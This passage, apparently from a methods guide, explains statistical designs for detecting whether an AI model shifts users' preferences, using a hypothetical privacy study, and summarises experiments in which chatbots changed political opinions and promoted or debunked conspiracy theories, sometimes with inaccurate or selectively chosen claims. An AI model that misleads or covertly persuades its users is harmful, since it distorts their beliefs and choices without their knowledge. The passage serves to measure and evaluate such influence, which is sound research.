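In 1991, the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed dividing a patient's change by this figure to judge whether therapy had made a difference. The result is called the reliable change index. Random error alone would produce an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the privacy study, one person's rating must therefore move by 1.96 × 19.4, or about 38 points, to count as a reliable change. Someone who starts at 62 would have to rise to 100, and someone who starts at 30 could never show a reliable fall.

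| Reliability | Standard deviation of changes with no effect | Change needed in one person | Average absolute change from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30.6 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 49 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 19.4 | 38 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 11.2 | 22 | 9 |

Passing the 38-point mark is weak evidence that the assistant changed a particular user. If changes follow a bell curve and the assistant lowers everyone's concern by 5 points, about 27 of the 500 people in the assistant group will show a reliable fall, compared with about 16 of the 500 who never used it. The company can conclude that the assistant produced around 11 extra reliable falls, but it can't tell in which 11 people.

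Averaging four surveys of each person before the month and four after it would halve the error in each person's before and after scores, provided the errors were independent. The necessary change would then drop from 38 points to 19.

The last column of the table shows why reports that "users' answers moved by 15 points on average" can be misleading. Errors don't cancel out when absolute changes are averaged, just as they don't in distances between rankings. With a reliability of 0.7, the average absolute change is about 15 points even if nobody's preferences have changed. In the privacy study, it would be about 16.4 points in the assistant group and 15.5 in the other, so a real shift of 5 points would raise the average absolute change by less than 1 point.

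### Random assignment and difference in differences

The average shift is much easier to measure than one person's shift, because most of the errors cancel out. The company calculates it as a difference in differences:

shift = (55 − 62) − (60 − 62) = −5.

The standard error, which measures how much this estimate would vary from study to study, is 19.4 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −7.4 to −2.6. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, although a 5-point drop in one person's score would not be evidence that their preferences had changed.

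Because the company assigned people at random, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. News stories, the passing of time and practice with the survey then affect both groups in the same way. To keep the comparison fair, the company must count everyone as part of the group they were assigned to, even people who never opened the assistant. If it dropped them, it would be comparing willing users with a mixture of willing and unwilling people.

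Random assignment also deals with regression to the mean. A rating of 90 is 28 points above the average of 62, and some of that gap is probably chance. With a reliability of 0.7, people who start at 90 will average about 62 + 0.7 × 28 = 81.6 the next time, even if nothing happens to them in between. A company that followed only its most worried users would see their concern fall by more than 8 points and might credit the assistant with reassuring them. Equally worried people in the control group would show the same fall.

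### Adjusting for the first answer

Difference in differences subtracts the whole of the first answer, including its error. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by predicting the final answer from the first:

end = a + b × start + shift × assistant

Here "assistant" is 1 for people in the assistant group and 0 for the others. The values of a, b and the shift are the ones that fit the data best. With a reliability of 0.7, b is about 0.7, so the method allows for regression to the mean.

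Suppose the assistant group had started at 64 by chance, 2 points above the control group. With a true shift of −5, it would end at about 56.4. Comparing only the final ratings gives a shift of −3.6, because part of the initial gap remains. Difference in differences gives −5.6, because the gap would have shrunk even without the intervention. The adjusted estimate is −5.0.

The three methods also differ in precision:

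| Method | 95% interval in the privacy study | People needed per group for an effect size of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare final ratings only | −8.1 to −1.9 | 390 |
| Difference in differences | −7.4 to −2.6 | 240 |
| Adjust for the first answer | −7.2 to −2.8 | 200 |

When a measure's reliability is below 0.5, as it is for many choice tasks, difference in differences is less precise than ignoring the first answer. In a large randomised study, adjusting for the first answer is never much worse than either alternative, so it is usually the best choice.

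Without random assignment, adjusting for baseline scores can create a shift that doesn't exist. Suppose people who choose to use an assistant have always averaged 70 on a measure of privacy concern, others have always averaged 62, and neither group changes. The adjustment treats the users' extra 8 points as partly luck and predicts that they will fall to 67.6. When they stay at 70, the assistant appears to have raised their concern by 2.4 points. Difference in differences correctly gives zero here, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That assumption fails if people start using an assistant because they are already becoming less worried about privacy. Researchers who have no control group sometimes simulate how preferences would have changed naturally, but then the result depends on the simulation.

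### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. If they compare final answers only, the number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = 15.7 / (effect size)².

For the privacy study's effect size of 0.2, this gives about 390 people per group, so 500 per group was enough. The number grows quickly as the effect shrinks, so an effect size of 0.034, less than 1 point on the company's scale, requires about 13,600 people per group. Adjusting for the first answer multiplies that number by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, reducing it to about 6,900.

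Small studies miss real shifts and exaggerate the ones they find. With 100 people in each group, the difference in differences must be at least 5.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true shift were 5 points, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it.

### People who drop out

Long studies lose many participants. Of the 1,410 people who took part in Keswani and colleagues' study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and only 404 of those completed at least three sessions. Meier and Sprenger had usable answers from 796 people in Boston in 2007, but only 203 of them gave usable answers again in 2008. Those who returned had higher incomes than those who didn't ($20,552 against $15,789 a year) and were about twice as likely to have a college degree.

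People who stay in a study may also be unusually consistent. Chuang and Schechter followed villagers who, years later, were still alive, hadn't moved away and were available for interviews. They think these people's preferences are probably more stable than average, which would mean that even the low correlations in their experiments are too high. The same may be true of the 530 people who returned for PRISM-X.

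If similar people leave both groups for similar reasons, the comparison between those who remain is still fair, though it may not apply to everyone. If the assistant itself makes some people leave, the company can calculate how much their absence could have biased the estimate. Suppose that 50 of the 500 people in the assistant group leave and the remaining 450 average 55, while everyone in the control group stays and averages 60. The full assistant group's average would be 49.5 if all the missing people would have answered 0, and 59.5 if they would all have answered 100. The shift is therefore between −10.5 and −0.5, before allowing for random error.

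These limits are extremely cautious, since 50 people who leave a study are unlikely to agree so completely. But if 60 users had left instead of 50, the company could no longer rule out a rise in concern with this method.

### What participants think the researchers want

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, which economists call experimenter demand. People who are asked about privacy after a month with an assistant could easily suspect that the company expects them to have changed. A control group doesn't fully solve the problem, because its members have less reason to suspect this.

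de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a way to limit how much this could matter. They deliberately put pressure on participants in both directions and measure the response. In the weak version, they tell some people that they expect them to do more of something than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. If the unspoken pressure in the original study was milder than this, the answer that people would have given without any pressure lies between the two results.

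Across 11 standard tasks, with about 19,000 participants in total, the gap between the two results averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In the strong version, de Quidt and colleagues told participants that doing more, or less, than usual would be a favour to the researchers, and the average gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations.

In the privacy study, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3.2 points. The company could give the weak messages to random parts of each group just before the final survey, with results like these:

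| Group | Told to expect less concern | Told nothing | Told to expect more concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 53.4 | 55 | 56.6 |
| No assistant | 58.4 | 60 | 61.6 |

The largest possible fall is the assistant group's lowest figure minus the control group's highest, or 53.4 − 61.6 = −8.2. The smallest is the assistant group's highest figure minus the control group's lowest, or 56.6 − 58.4 = −1.8. Since even the smallest result is a fall, demand of this strength couldn't explain the whole shift. If the company used the strong messages and found a gap of 15 points in each group, the range would be −20 to +10, and it couldn't be sure of the shift's direction.

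De Quidt and colleagues think the weak version is enough for most studies, because ordinary experiments rarely give such clear hints. But their tasks were mostly economic games and decisions, and people may be more willing to adjust an opinion when no money depends on it. The method also assumes that people try to please researchers rather than defy them, and the average responses in their experiments support this. Asking the same person before and after probably makes demand stronger than asking different people, so the company should mix the privacy questions with others on different topics.

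### The effect of being asked

Taking part in a study can itself change how people behave later. In one of Chuang and Schechter's 2002 experiments, villagers sent money to an anonymous partner, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Five years later, the villagers decided how much to give to other households. Those who had doubled their money in the earlier game gave almost 1,000 guaraníes more, out of a possible 14,000, than those who had only got their money back.

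This result is tentative because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Chuang and Schechter also found no effect on gifts in everyday life, so they think players had learned how people behave in such games rather than become more generous in general.

Even if a control group answers the same questions, comparing the groups won't remove any effect of the questions that depends on the assistant. For example, the first survey might prompt users to ask the assistant whether their chats are safe, and a reassuring reply might lower their concern. To check for this, the company could skip the first survey for a random half of each group.

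| Group | Final rating, asked twice | Final rating, asked only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 55 | 58 |
| No assistant | 60 | 60 |
| Difference | −5 | −2 |

With these results, the assistant would lower concern by 5 points among people who had just thought about privacy, but by only 2 points among the rest. The 2-point figure would be the better estimate of the assistant's effect on ordinary customers, who don't take a survey before they sign up. But it would be less precise, because the people it comes from gave no first answer to adjust for.

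### Opposite shifts that cancel out

The spread of the changes can help show whether the average shift of −5 came from every user's rating falling a little or a few users' ratings falling a lot, but two noisy ratings per user are not enough to identify those few.

If the assistant affects everyone equally, the changes have the same standard deviation in both groups, 19.4 points. If it lowers a fifth of users' scores by 25 points, and the noise is unrelated to which users are affected, the standard deviation in the assistant group rises to 21.8. It would also rise to 21.8 if half the users gained 10 points and half lost 10, even though the average shift would be zero. With 500 people in each group, the company would have a reasonable chance of detecting this difference in standard deviation.

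People can change by different amounts even when the spreads are equal. An assistant that pushes people towards moderate views could make worried users less worried and unworried users more worried, which would narrow the spread of the final ratings. The company can check for this by estimating the shift separately for people who started above and below the average.

Such comparisons need many more people. If the company splits both groups in half, the 95% interval for each half's shift is ±3.4 points. The interval for the difference between the two shifts is ±4.8 points, twice as wide as the interval for the overall shift. The company should also choose the subgroups before looking at the results. If it tests 20 subgroups in which the intervention had no effect, it should expect about one false positive at the usual 5% level.

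### The choice of baseline

All these methods estimate a shift relative to whatever the control group does. In the privacy study, the control group had no assistant. The company could instead have randomly assigned people to several comparison groups:

| Baseline | Average final rating | Shift with the assistant (55) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | −5 |
| Fixed AI-written text on the same subjects | 58 | −3 |
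| Last year's version of the assistant | 56 | −1 |
| Conversations with a human adviser | 53 | +2 |

All four shifts are correct. The first is the total effect of giving people the assistant, including the effect of giving up other activities to make time for it. The comparison with fixed text removes the effect of reading similar information and leaves the effect of conversation and of anything the assistant says that the text doesn't. Rahman and colleagues used this kind of baseline in their study of chatbots and value priorities.

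Comparing an update with last year's version is the most useful way to decide whether it makes things worse, but this can miss small shifts that add up. If each yearly version lowers concern by 1 point compared with the one before, every update will look almost harmless, but after five updates users' concern will be 5 points lower than the original would have left it. The company should therefore also compare each version with one fixed baseline.

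A human baseline matters when the assistant replaces a person. In the table, users end up more concerned about privacy than they would have been after talking to a human adviser, perhaps because people grow used to confiding in the adviser. Someone who objects to the 5-point fall might also have to object to human advisers. But an assistant can shift millions of people in the same direction, which no single adviser can do, so a human baseline isn't enough to judge whether the shift is acceptable.

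Studies also need more participants when the baseline resembles the assistant. A shift of −1 point is an effect size of 0.04, and detecting it takes about 9,800 people per group, or about 5,000 after adjusting for each person's first answer.

It is becoming hard to maintain a control group that doesn't use AI. Among the people who returned for PRISM-X, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1% in under two years. If 30% of the control group used a similar assistant on their own during the month, and it had the same effect on them, the control group would end at 58.5 and the measured shift would be −3.5 instead of −5. The company should ask both groups what other AI systems they used. It shouldn't simply remove the control participants who used one, since they may have cared less about privacy from the start.

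## Telling a change in preferences from a change in beliefs

Random assignment can show that the assistant lowered what users would pay for privacy by $1.20 a month, but not whether they now want privacy less or think their chats are safer.

Consider the user whose willingness to pay for the private mode fell from $6.00 to $4.50. Suppose she pays only to avoid a leak, expects no leaks in private mode, and weighs a risk by multiplying its probability by the harm:

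willingness to pay = chance of a leak × value of avoiding it

At the start, she thinks a leak is 10% likely in any month and values avoiding one at $60, which gives $6.00. Her final $4.50 fits equally well with a change only in her belief (to 7.5%), a change only in her preference (to $45), or a change in both (such as to 9% and $50). Any other pair with the same product also fits.

Telling a change in preferences from a change in beliefs is an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations and collecting more data of the same kind won't show which is right. The problem arises because preferences determine choice only together with expectations, as Rosenberg (1985) puts it in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*.

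### Whether tastes change at all

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones, which don't rest on any other preference. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets probably won't care which she gets. If she learns that the left one has won, she will want it. Her preference for the left ticket is derived from that information and her existing preference for winning. Similarly, if the user has only come to think leaks are rarer, her derived preference for the private mode has weakened, but her fundamental preferences haven't changed.

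Some economists have doubted that fundamental preferences change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed explaining behaviour as if tastes were stable over time and similar between people. On their account, people use products, time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone who listens to more music each year has become a better listener, so each hour gives her more enjoyment, but her taste for music hasn't changed. Advertising, in their view, works by making people believe, correctly or not, that they get more of what they want from a product.

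In the privacy study, people might really want peace of mind. Stigler and Becker would look for evidence that the assistant had persuaded users that ordinary chats provide almost as much of it as private ones. They would also consider users' skills. If users had learned to make good use of their old messages, they would lose more by deleting them, even if their fear of leaks and their estimate of the risk stayed the same.

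Stigler and Becker acknowledged that nobody can directly prove their thesis that tastes are stable, but defended it as the more productive way to do research. Strohmaier and Messerli object that explaining behaviour with stable tastes sometimes requires assumptions as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace. To explain heroin addiction, for example, Stigler and Becker assumed that users want "euphoria", that each dose makes future euphoria more costly to produce, and that demand for it hardly responds to this cost. Since heroin acts on the nervous system, it may simply change what people want. But Strohmaier and Messerli warn that it is easy to explain any puzzling behaviour by saying preferences have changed.

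The *Preferences* entry by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that preferences can change because beliefs change or because people come to value things differently. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste. Hunger, by contrast, varies with blood sugar, and it would be strange to say that adults give up childhood games only because they have learned new facts about them.

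Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe how a person's preferences can change without new facts or new priorities. In their model, she ranks options by the properties salient to her at the time, and how she weighs those properties against one another stays the same. A user might prefer a private app when she is thinking about both privacy and price, but a free one when she is thinking only about price. A month of conversations about saving money could therefore change her choice without changing her beliefs about leaks.

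Dietrich and List think some changes in preference, but not all, could be explained as responses to new information. Explaining a change this way assumes that the person had already considered each possibility and given it some probability, but people often haven't thought of a property until someone mentions it. People also plan for changes in their own preferences. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects to want wine once inside, even if he doesn't expect to learn anything about wine there.

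In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people partly choose what to want. They adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. The online appendix by Bernheim and colleagues includes a formula for choosing a new worldview:

score = (1 − λ) × utility according to the new worldview + λ × utility according to the current one

Both utilities are for what the person would do under the new worldview, and λ is the weight she gives to her current worldview. Suppose a guarded user gets 6 units of utility from the private mode. If she became more open, she would use the ordinary mode, which is worth 8 units according to the open worldview but only 2 according to her guarded one. Staying guarded scores 6 and becoming open scores 8 − 6λ, so she changes if λ is below one third. That would be a real change in what she wants, but because she helped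 choose it, it wouldn't clearly count as value drift.

If Stigler and Becker are right, the shift in the privacy study should disappear once researchers account for beliefs, prices, incomes and skills. If some of it remains, the other accounts become more plausible, although researchers may always have missed a belief.

### Measuring beliefs alongside choices

The simplest method is to ask participants how likely they think a leak is as well as what they would pay. Dividing the price by the probability gives the implied value of avoiding a leak. The averages might look like this at the end of the month:

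| Group | Willingness to pay | Stated chance of a leak | Implied value of avoiding a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $4.50 | 9% | $50 |
| No assistant | $5.70 | 9.5% | $60 |

If the assistant had changed only the value, users would have paid 9.5% × $50 = $4.75, so the change in preference accounts for $0.95 of the $1.20 shift and the change in belief for the other $0.25. Changing the belief first instead attributes $0.90 to preference and $0.30 to belief. Either way, at least three quarters of the shift is a change in preference.

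This depends on people stating their beliefs accurately. If a user who would pay $6 believes a leak is 10% likely but says 5%, the value seems to be $120 instead of $60. Small errors matter a great deal when the probability is low. Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts, but only if someone later finds out how many leaks there were.

People may also adjust their beliefs to suit their wants. A user who has come to find the private mode annoying may tell herself that leaks hardly ever happen. The calculation would then attribute part of the shift to belief, although the change in preference caused the change in belief.

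The stated probability covers only one belief. Users may also have changed their minds about how much damage a leak would do, or whether the private mode deletes anything. The calculation would count either change as a change in preference.

### Fixing the facts in the question

Researchers can try to hold beliefs constant instead of measuring them. The company might ask, "Suppose an independent audit has found that 10% of users who store their chats have them leaked each month, and that no one in private mode has their chats leaked. What would you pay for private mode?" The table shows how the user would answer under each explanation.

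| Chance of a leak in the question | Start | End, if only her belief changed | End, if only her preference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | $6.00 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 5% | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.25 |
| 10% | $6.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $12.00 | $12.00 | $9.00 |

Unlike the ordinary question, the others can distinguish between the explanations. Asking about several probabilities also shows whether she takes them into account. If she would pay $6.00 whatever the risk, her answers reveal little about how much she wants to avoid a leak.

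The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of belief-driven change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, explains why this should work. Write U(X) for how desirable X is to a person now, and U_A(X) for how desirable it will be once she accepts that A is true. If only her beliefs change, then

U_A(X) = U(A and X).

Learning a fact makes her want what she would already have wanted if she had supposed it was true. The company can test this by asking her at the start what she would pay if a leak were 7.5% likely. Say she answers $4.50 and later comes to believe the 7.5% figure. If she then pays $4.50, learning the fact is enough to explain the change. If she pays only $3.00, something else has changed too.

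This method can fail because people may not accept the stated facts. A user who has spent a month hearing that leaks are rare may read "10%", think it is too high, and answer as if it were 7.5%. She would then offer $4.50, exactly as if her preference had changed. The company can catch some of these cases by asking participants afterwards how likely they thought a leak was in the imagined case. It can also specify what the leaked messages contain and who would read them, but each added detail makes the question less like a choice participants would really face.

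### Giving the control group the same information

The company could also give a second control group the facts that the assistant gave its users. Since the assistant says different things to different people, each person in this group could read a list of the factual claims from one user's chats. Suppose these readers would pay $5.00, people who read nothing would pay $5.70, and users of the assistant would pay $4.50. The information alone would then explain $0.70 of the $1.20 drop in willingness to pay, and something else about using the assistant would explain the other $0.50.

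However, the $0.50 could come from a difference in beliefs rather than a change in preferences. The same information can produce different beliefs if people trust a conversation more than a list, or if the assistant answers their particular doubts. So the company should also check whether the two groups give the same estimate of the risk.

If they do, what remains could come from salience or from the experience of using the assistant. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. Users who chose to confide in an assistant every day may have come to value openness this way, while people who only read a list made no such choice.

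The $0.70 may not all reflect a change in beliefs either, because information can also change fundamental preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who loses her taste for social events after learning from a letter that a loved one has died. The letter changes what she wants without giving her a reason to think that parties are worse than she believed. A list that included a distressing story about surveillance could have a similar effect.

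### Correcting false claims

If the assistant misled people, researchers can correct its claims and see whether the shift reverses. The best example is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,996 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. Each then exchanged up to ten messages with an AI system, which the researchers had randomly instructed to argue for or against the theory.

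The first of four studies used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The two effects did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount. The standard version had similar effects in the second study, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

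After the AI had tried to convince people of a theory, they all read that it might have used false information, then talked with a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it dropped by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. One participant began with 49% confidence that the government was spreading chemtrails to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

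The people in these studies rated what they thought was true, not what they wanted. The results therefore show that AI can change beliefs in either direction and that promptly correcting a false belief can undo it, but they don't show that a correction would undo a change in preference. Every group received the correction, so it is hard to know how much of the increase in belief would have faded anyway. The written warning may also have lowered belief even without the rebuttals.

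Correction is also less useful when the claims are true. In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it refused or ended up arguing against it. Belief still rose by 4.6 points on average. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second. An AI can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a correction that only rebuts falsehoods can't fix.

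To apply this method to privacy, suppose the assistant wrongly told users that the messaging app encrypts stored chats. After the final survey, the company tells both groups the truth and asks its questions again. If the correction restores the assistant group's estimate of the risk to the control group's level, there are two main possibilities:

- Willingness to pay also returns to the control group's level. The shift probably depended on the false belief.
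- Willingness to pay stays lower. Users probably want privacy less, unless the assistant also changed a belief that nobody corrected.

If users still think leaks are unlikely, the correction has failed and the company can learn little about their preferences from the result. So the company has to measure beliefs again as well as prices.

A shift that doesn't reverse may still have begun with a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who dislikes luxury goods because he grew up poor. If he avoids them only because he thinks they will ruin him, showing him his bank balance should end the aversion. But if the aversion has become part of his character, as it may have, he still won't want luxuries even when he knows he can afford them. Similarly, a user who stops guarding her messages because she thinks they are encrypted may get used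 to not caring who reads them.

Reversal isn't conclusive evidence of a mere change in belief either. If the letter about the death turned out to be a mistake, the outgoing person might start enjoying parties again, even though the news had changed her fundamental preferences. A correction can also cause a new shift, because users who learn that the assistant misled them may become more protective of their privacy than before. Suppose the assistant changed users' preferences, lowering what they would pay by $0.50, and anger at being misled then raised it by $0.50. The company would see a full reversal and wrongly conclude that their preferences had never changed.

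### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis uses statistics to split an effect into a part that passes through a measured variable, here belief, and a part that doesn't. Researchers estimate two equations:

chance of a leak = constant + a × assistant + error

willingness to pay = constant + c × assistant + b × chance of a leak + error

As before, "assistant" is 1 for the assistant group and 0 for the others. The indirect effect through belief is a × b, and the direct effect is c. In the privacy study, the assistant lowers the stated chance of a leak by 0.5 percentage points. If each percentage point adds $0.60 to willingness to pay, the indirect effect is −0.5 × $0.60 = −$0.30. The direct effect is the remaining −$0.90.

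This requires the strong assumption that nothing else influences both beliefs about leaks and willingness to pay, once researchers account for the group and any other measured variables. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because the company randomly assigned the assistant, not the beliefs. For example, anxious people may think that leaks are more likely and also pay more for privacy for other reasons. If this raised the estimate of b to $1.20, the indirect effect would appear to be −$0.60, and the company would wrongly attribute half of the shift to belief, however many people it surveyed.

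A better way to estimate b is to vary the belief at random. The company could show half of each group a genuine audit with reassuring results and the other half a genuine audit with worrying ones, then compare what the two halves would pay. This also shows whether b differs between the groups, which the equations above assume it doesn't. But a belief formed by reading an audit may affect people differently from one formed over a month of conversation, and the audit may change more than their estimate of the risk.

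The last study by Costello and colleagues shows why the part of an effect that doesn't pass through a measured belief isn't always a change in preference. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after talking with one of four newer AI models, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI was told to argue for it, that share rose by no more than 8.8 points with any model, and it fell with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory anyway. The other three models changed beliefs by broadly similar amounts in both directions.

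The difference in sharing remained even among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side. They may have cared more about not spreading falsehoods, which would be a change in preference. They may also have come to expect that others would think less of them for sharing the theory, which is another belief. Selecting people by how their beliefs changed also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because people an AI can't persuade to believe a theory may differ from people it can't persuade to doubt one.

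### When values and facts are hard to separate

All these methods assume that researchers can tell which part of an answer is a belief. That is fairly easy when the question is about the chance of a leak, but much harder for a statement such as "It would be harmful if a stranger read my messages." Whether a user agrees depends partly on what she expects the stranger to do and partly on how much she minds a stranger reading her messages at all. If she stops agreeing after a month with the assistant, she may have learned that strangers rarely misuse messages, or she may no longer mind them reading hers.

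Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a sharp line between preferences and beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some argue that certain preferences are a kind of belief, for example about what is good. The usual reply is that beliefs should fit the world, whereas people try to make the world fit their desires. Critics also argue that treating desires as beliefs conflicts with standard decision theory.

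People who want the same thing may want it for different reasons. Strohmaier and Messerli describe one person who obeys God's commands because she wants to do good and believes God commands people to do good, and another who wants to do good because she wants to obey God. New information about what God commands would affect them differently. Some people may also want a thing both for its own sake and for its effects. For example, a citizen may value democracy in itself and also because she thinks it reduces corruption.

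Privacy is probably like this for many users. To find out, the company can ask what they would pay for the private mode if there were no chance that anyone would read their stored chats. A user who would still pay $2.00 wants something besides protection from leaks, perhaps because she thinks the company has no right to keep her messages. If her answer falls to $0.50 after a month, a lower estimate of the risk can't explain it. But she may have changed her mind about whether storing messages wrongs anyone, and it isn't clear whether that view is a factual belief, a value, or some of both. In such cases, the company should report the change in her answer without trying to divide it between beliefs and preferences.

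### Why the distinction matters for flagging drift

Value drift is a change in what people want, so a lower willingness to pay isn't evidence of it if users have learned that their chats are safe. If the messaging app really had improved its security, a well-informed person's willingness to pay could reasonably fall from $6.00 to $4.50, and treating that fall as drift would penalise an assistant for telling the truth.

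The distinction also affects what the company should do. Accurate information can help users whom the assistant has misled, if they believe it, but it may not help users whose preferences have changed, and those users may not think anything needs fixing. False beliefs are worth correcting early, before users develop habits and preferences that remain after the beliefs are corrected.

One could reply that an evaluation shouldn't focus only on values, since misleading people about facts can harm them without changing what they want. Suppose a leak is 10% likely, but the assistant convinces the user that it is only 7.5% likely. Avoiding a leak is still worth $60 to her, so the private mode is worth $6.00, but she now thinks it is worth only $4.50. She turns it down at a price of $5, which leaves her $1.00 a month worse off by her own unchanged values.

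Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argues that economic research gives grounds for questioning people's choices only when they misunderstand how their options lead to outcomes. By that standard, it is easier to argue that the assistant harmed the user if it misled her than if it changed her preferences. If avoiding a leak is now worth only $45 to her, refusing to pay $5 is the right choice by her current values, and whether she has lost anything depends on whether her old values or her new ones should count.

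An evaluation should look for false beliefs as well as changes in preference, and report the two separately. An assistant could pass a test for value drift and still have led millions of people to make choices they would reject if they knew the facts.

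## How large and lasting the shifts caused by chatbots have been

Most studies of chatbots' influence measure political opinions right after a single conversation. Those opinions may not last, and they mix beliefs with preferences. A few studies have followed people for weeks or months, or recorded choices instead of opinions. The shifts in these studies range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

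### One political conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three UK experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political statements. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with a model for about nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 moved average agreement by 8.6 to 11.8 points.

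Much of this shift didn't require a conversation. People who only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved 6.9 points, and people who talked with it moved 3.6 points more. If the study had used the readers as its baseline, it would have measured a shift of 3.6 points instead of about 10.5.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

- telling it to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with just telling it to be persuasive
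- using ten times as much computing power to train it added 1.6 points
- giving it information about the participant added 0.4 points

Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which the developer had fine-tuned differently, caused shifts that were 3.5 points apart. A routine update to an assistant could therefore change its influence more than switching to a much larger model would. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

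People's views of presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that supported one side in an election. The think tank AEI reports the US results in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. More than 2,000 people took part, and about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

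Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump after talking with a chatbot, and that the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Americans probably already knew a lot about both candidates, which left less for a chatbot to tell them. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the effect fell by more than half when Lin's team stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence.

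*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, some people watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On a second issue, the chatbots increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement.

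These figures count people rather than scale points, so they can look larger than a 10-point change in average agreement even if opinions moved no further. Someone who moves one step on a five-point scale, from neutral to mild agreement, counts as a new supporter. The comparison with advertising is also between two formats that deliver different amounts of persuasion, since the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words.

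Telling the models to use facts was less reliable here. In the first experiment, it made little difference for three of the four models and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

### AI and skilled human persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The table shows how many points each kind of persuader moved people's agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

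| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and half had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. AI beat them by 5.9 points. However, the canvassers had to type their arguments to strangers, which probably isn't how they usually work.

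AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

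This suggests that much of the shift was in what people believed about the policies. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own. Longer messages may also have made the case seem stronger, or fast ones may have left people less time to think of objections.

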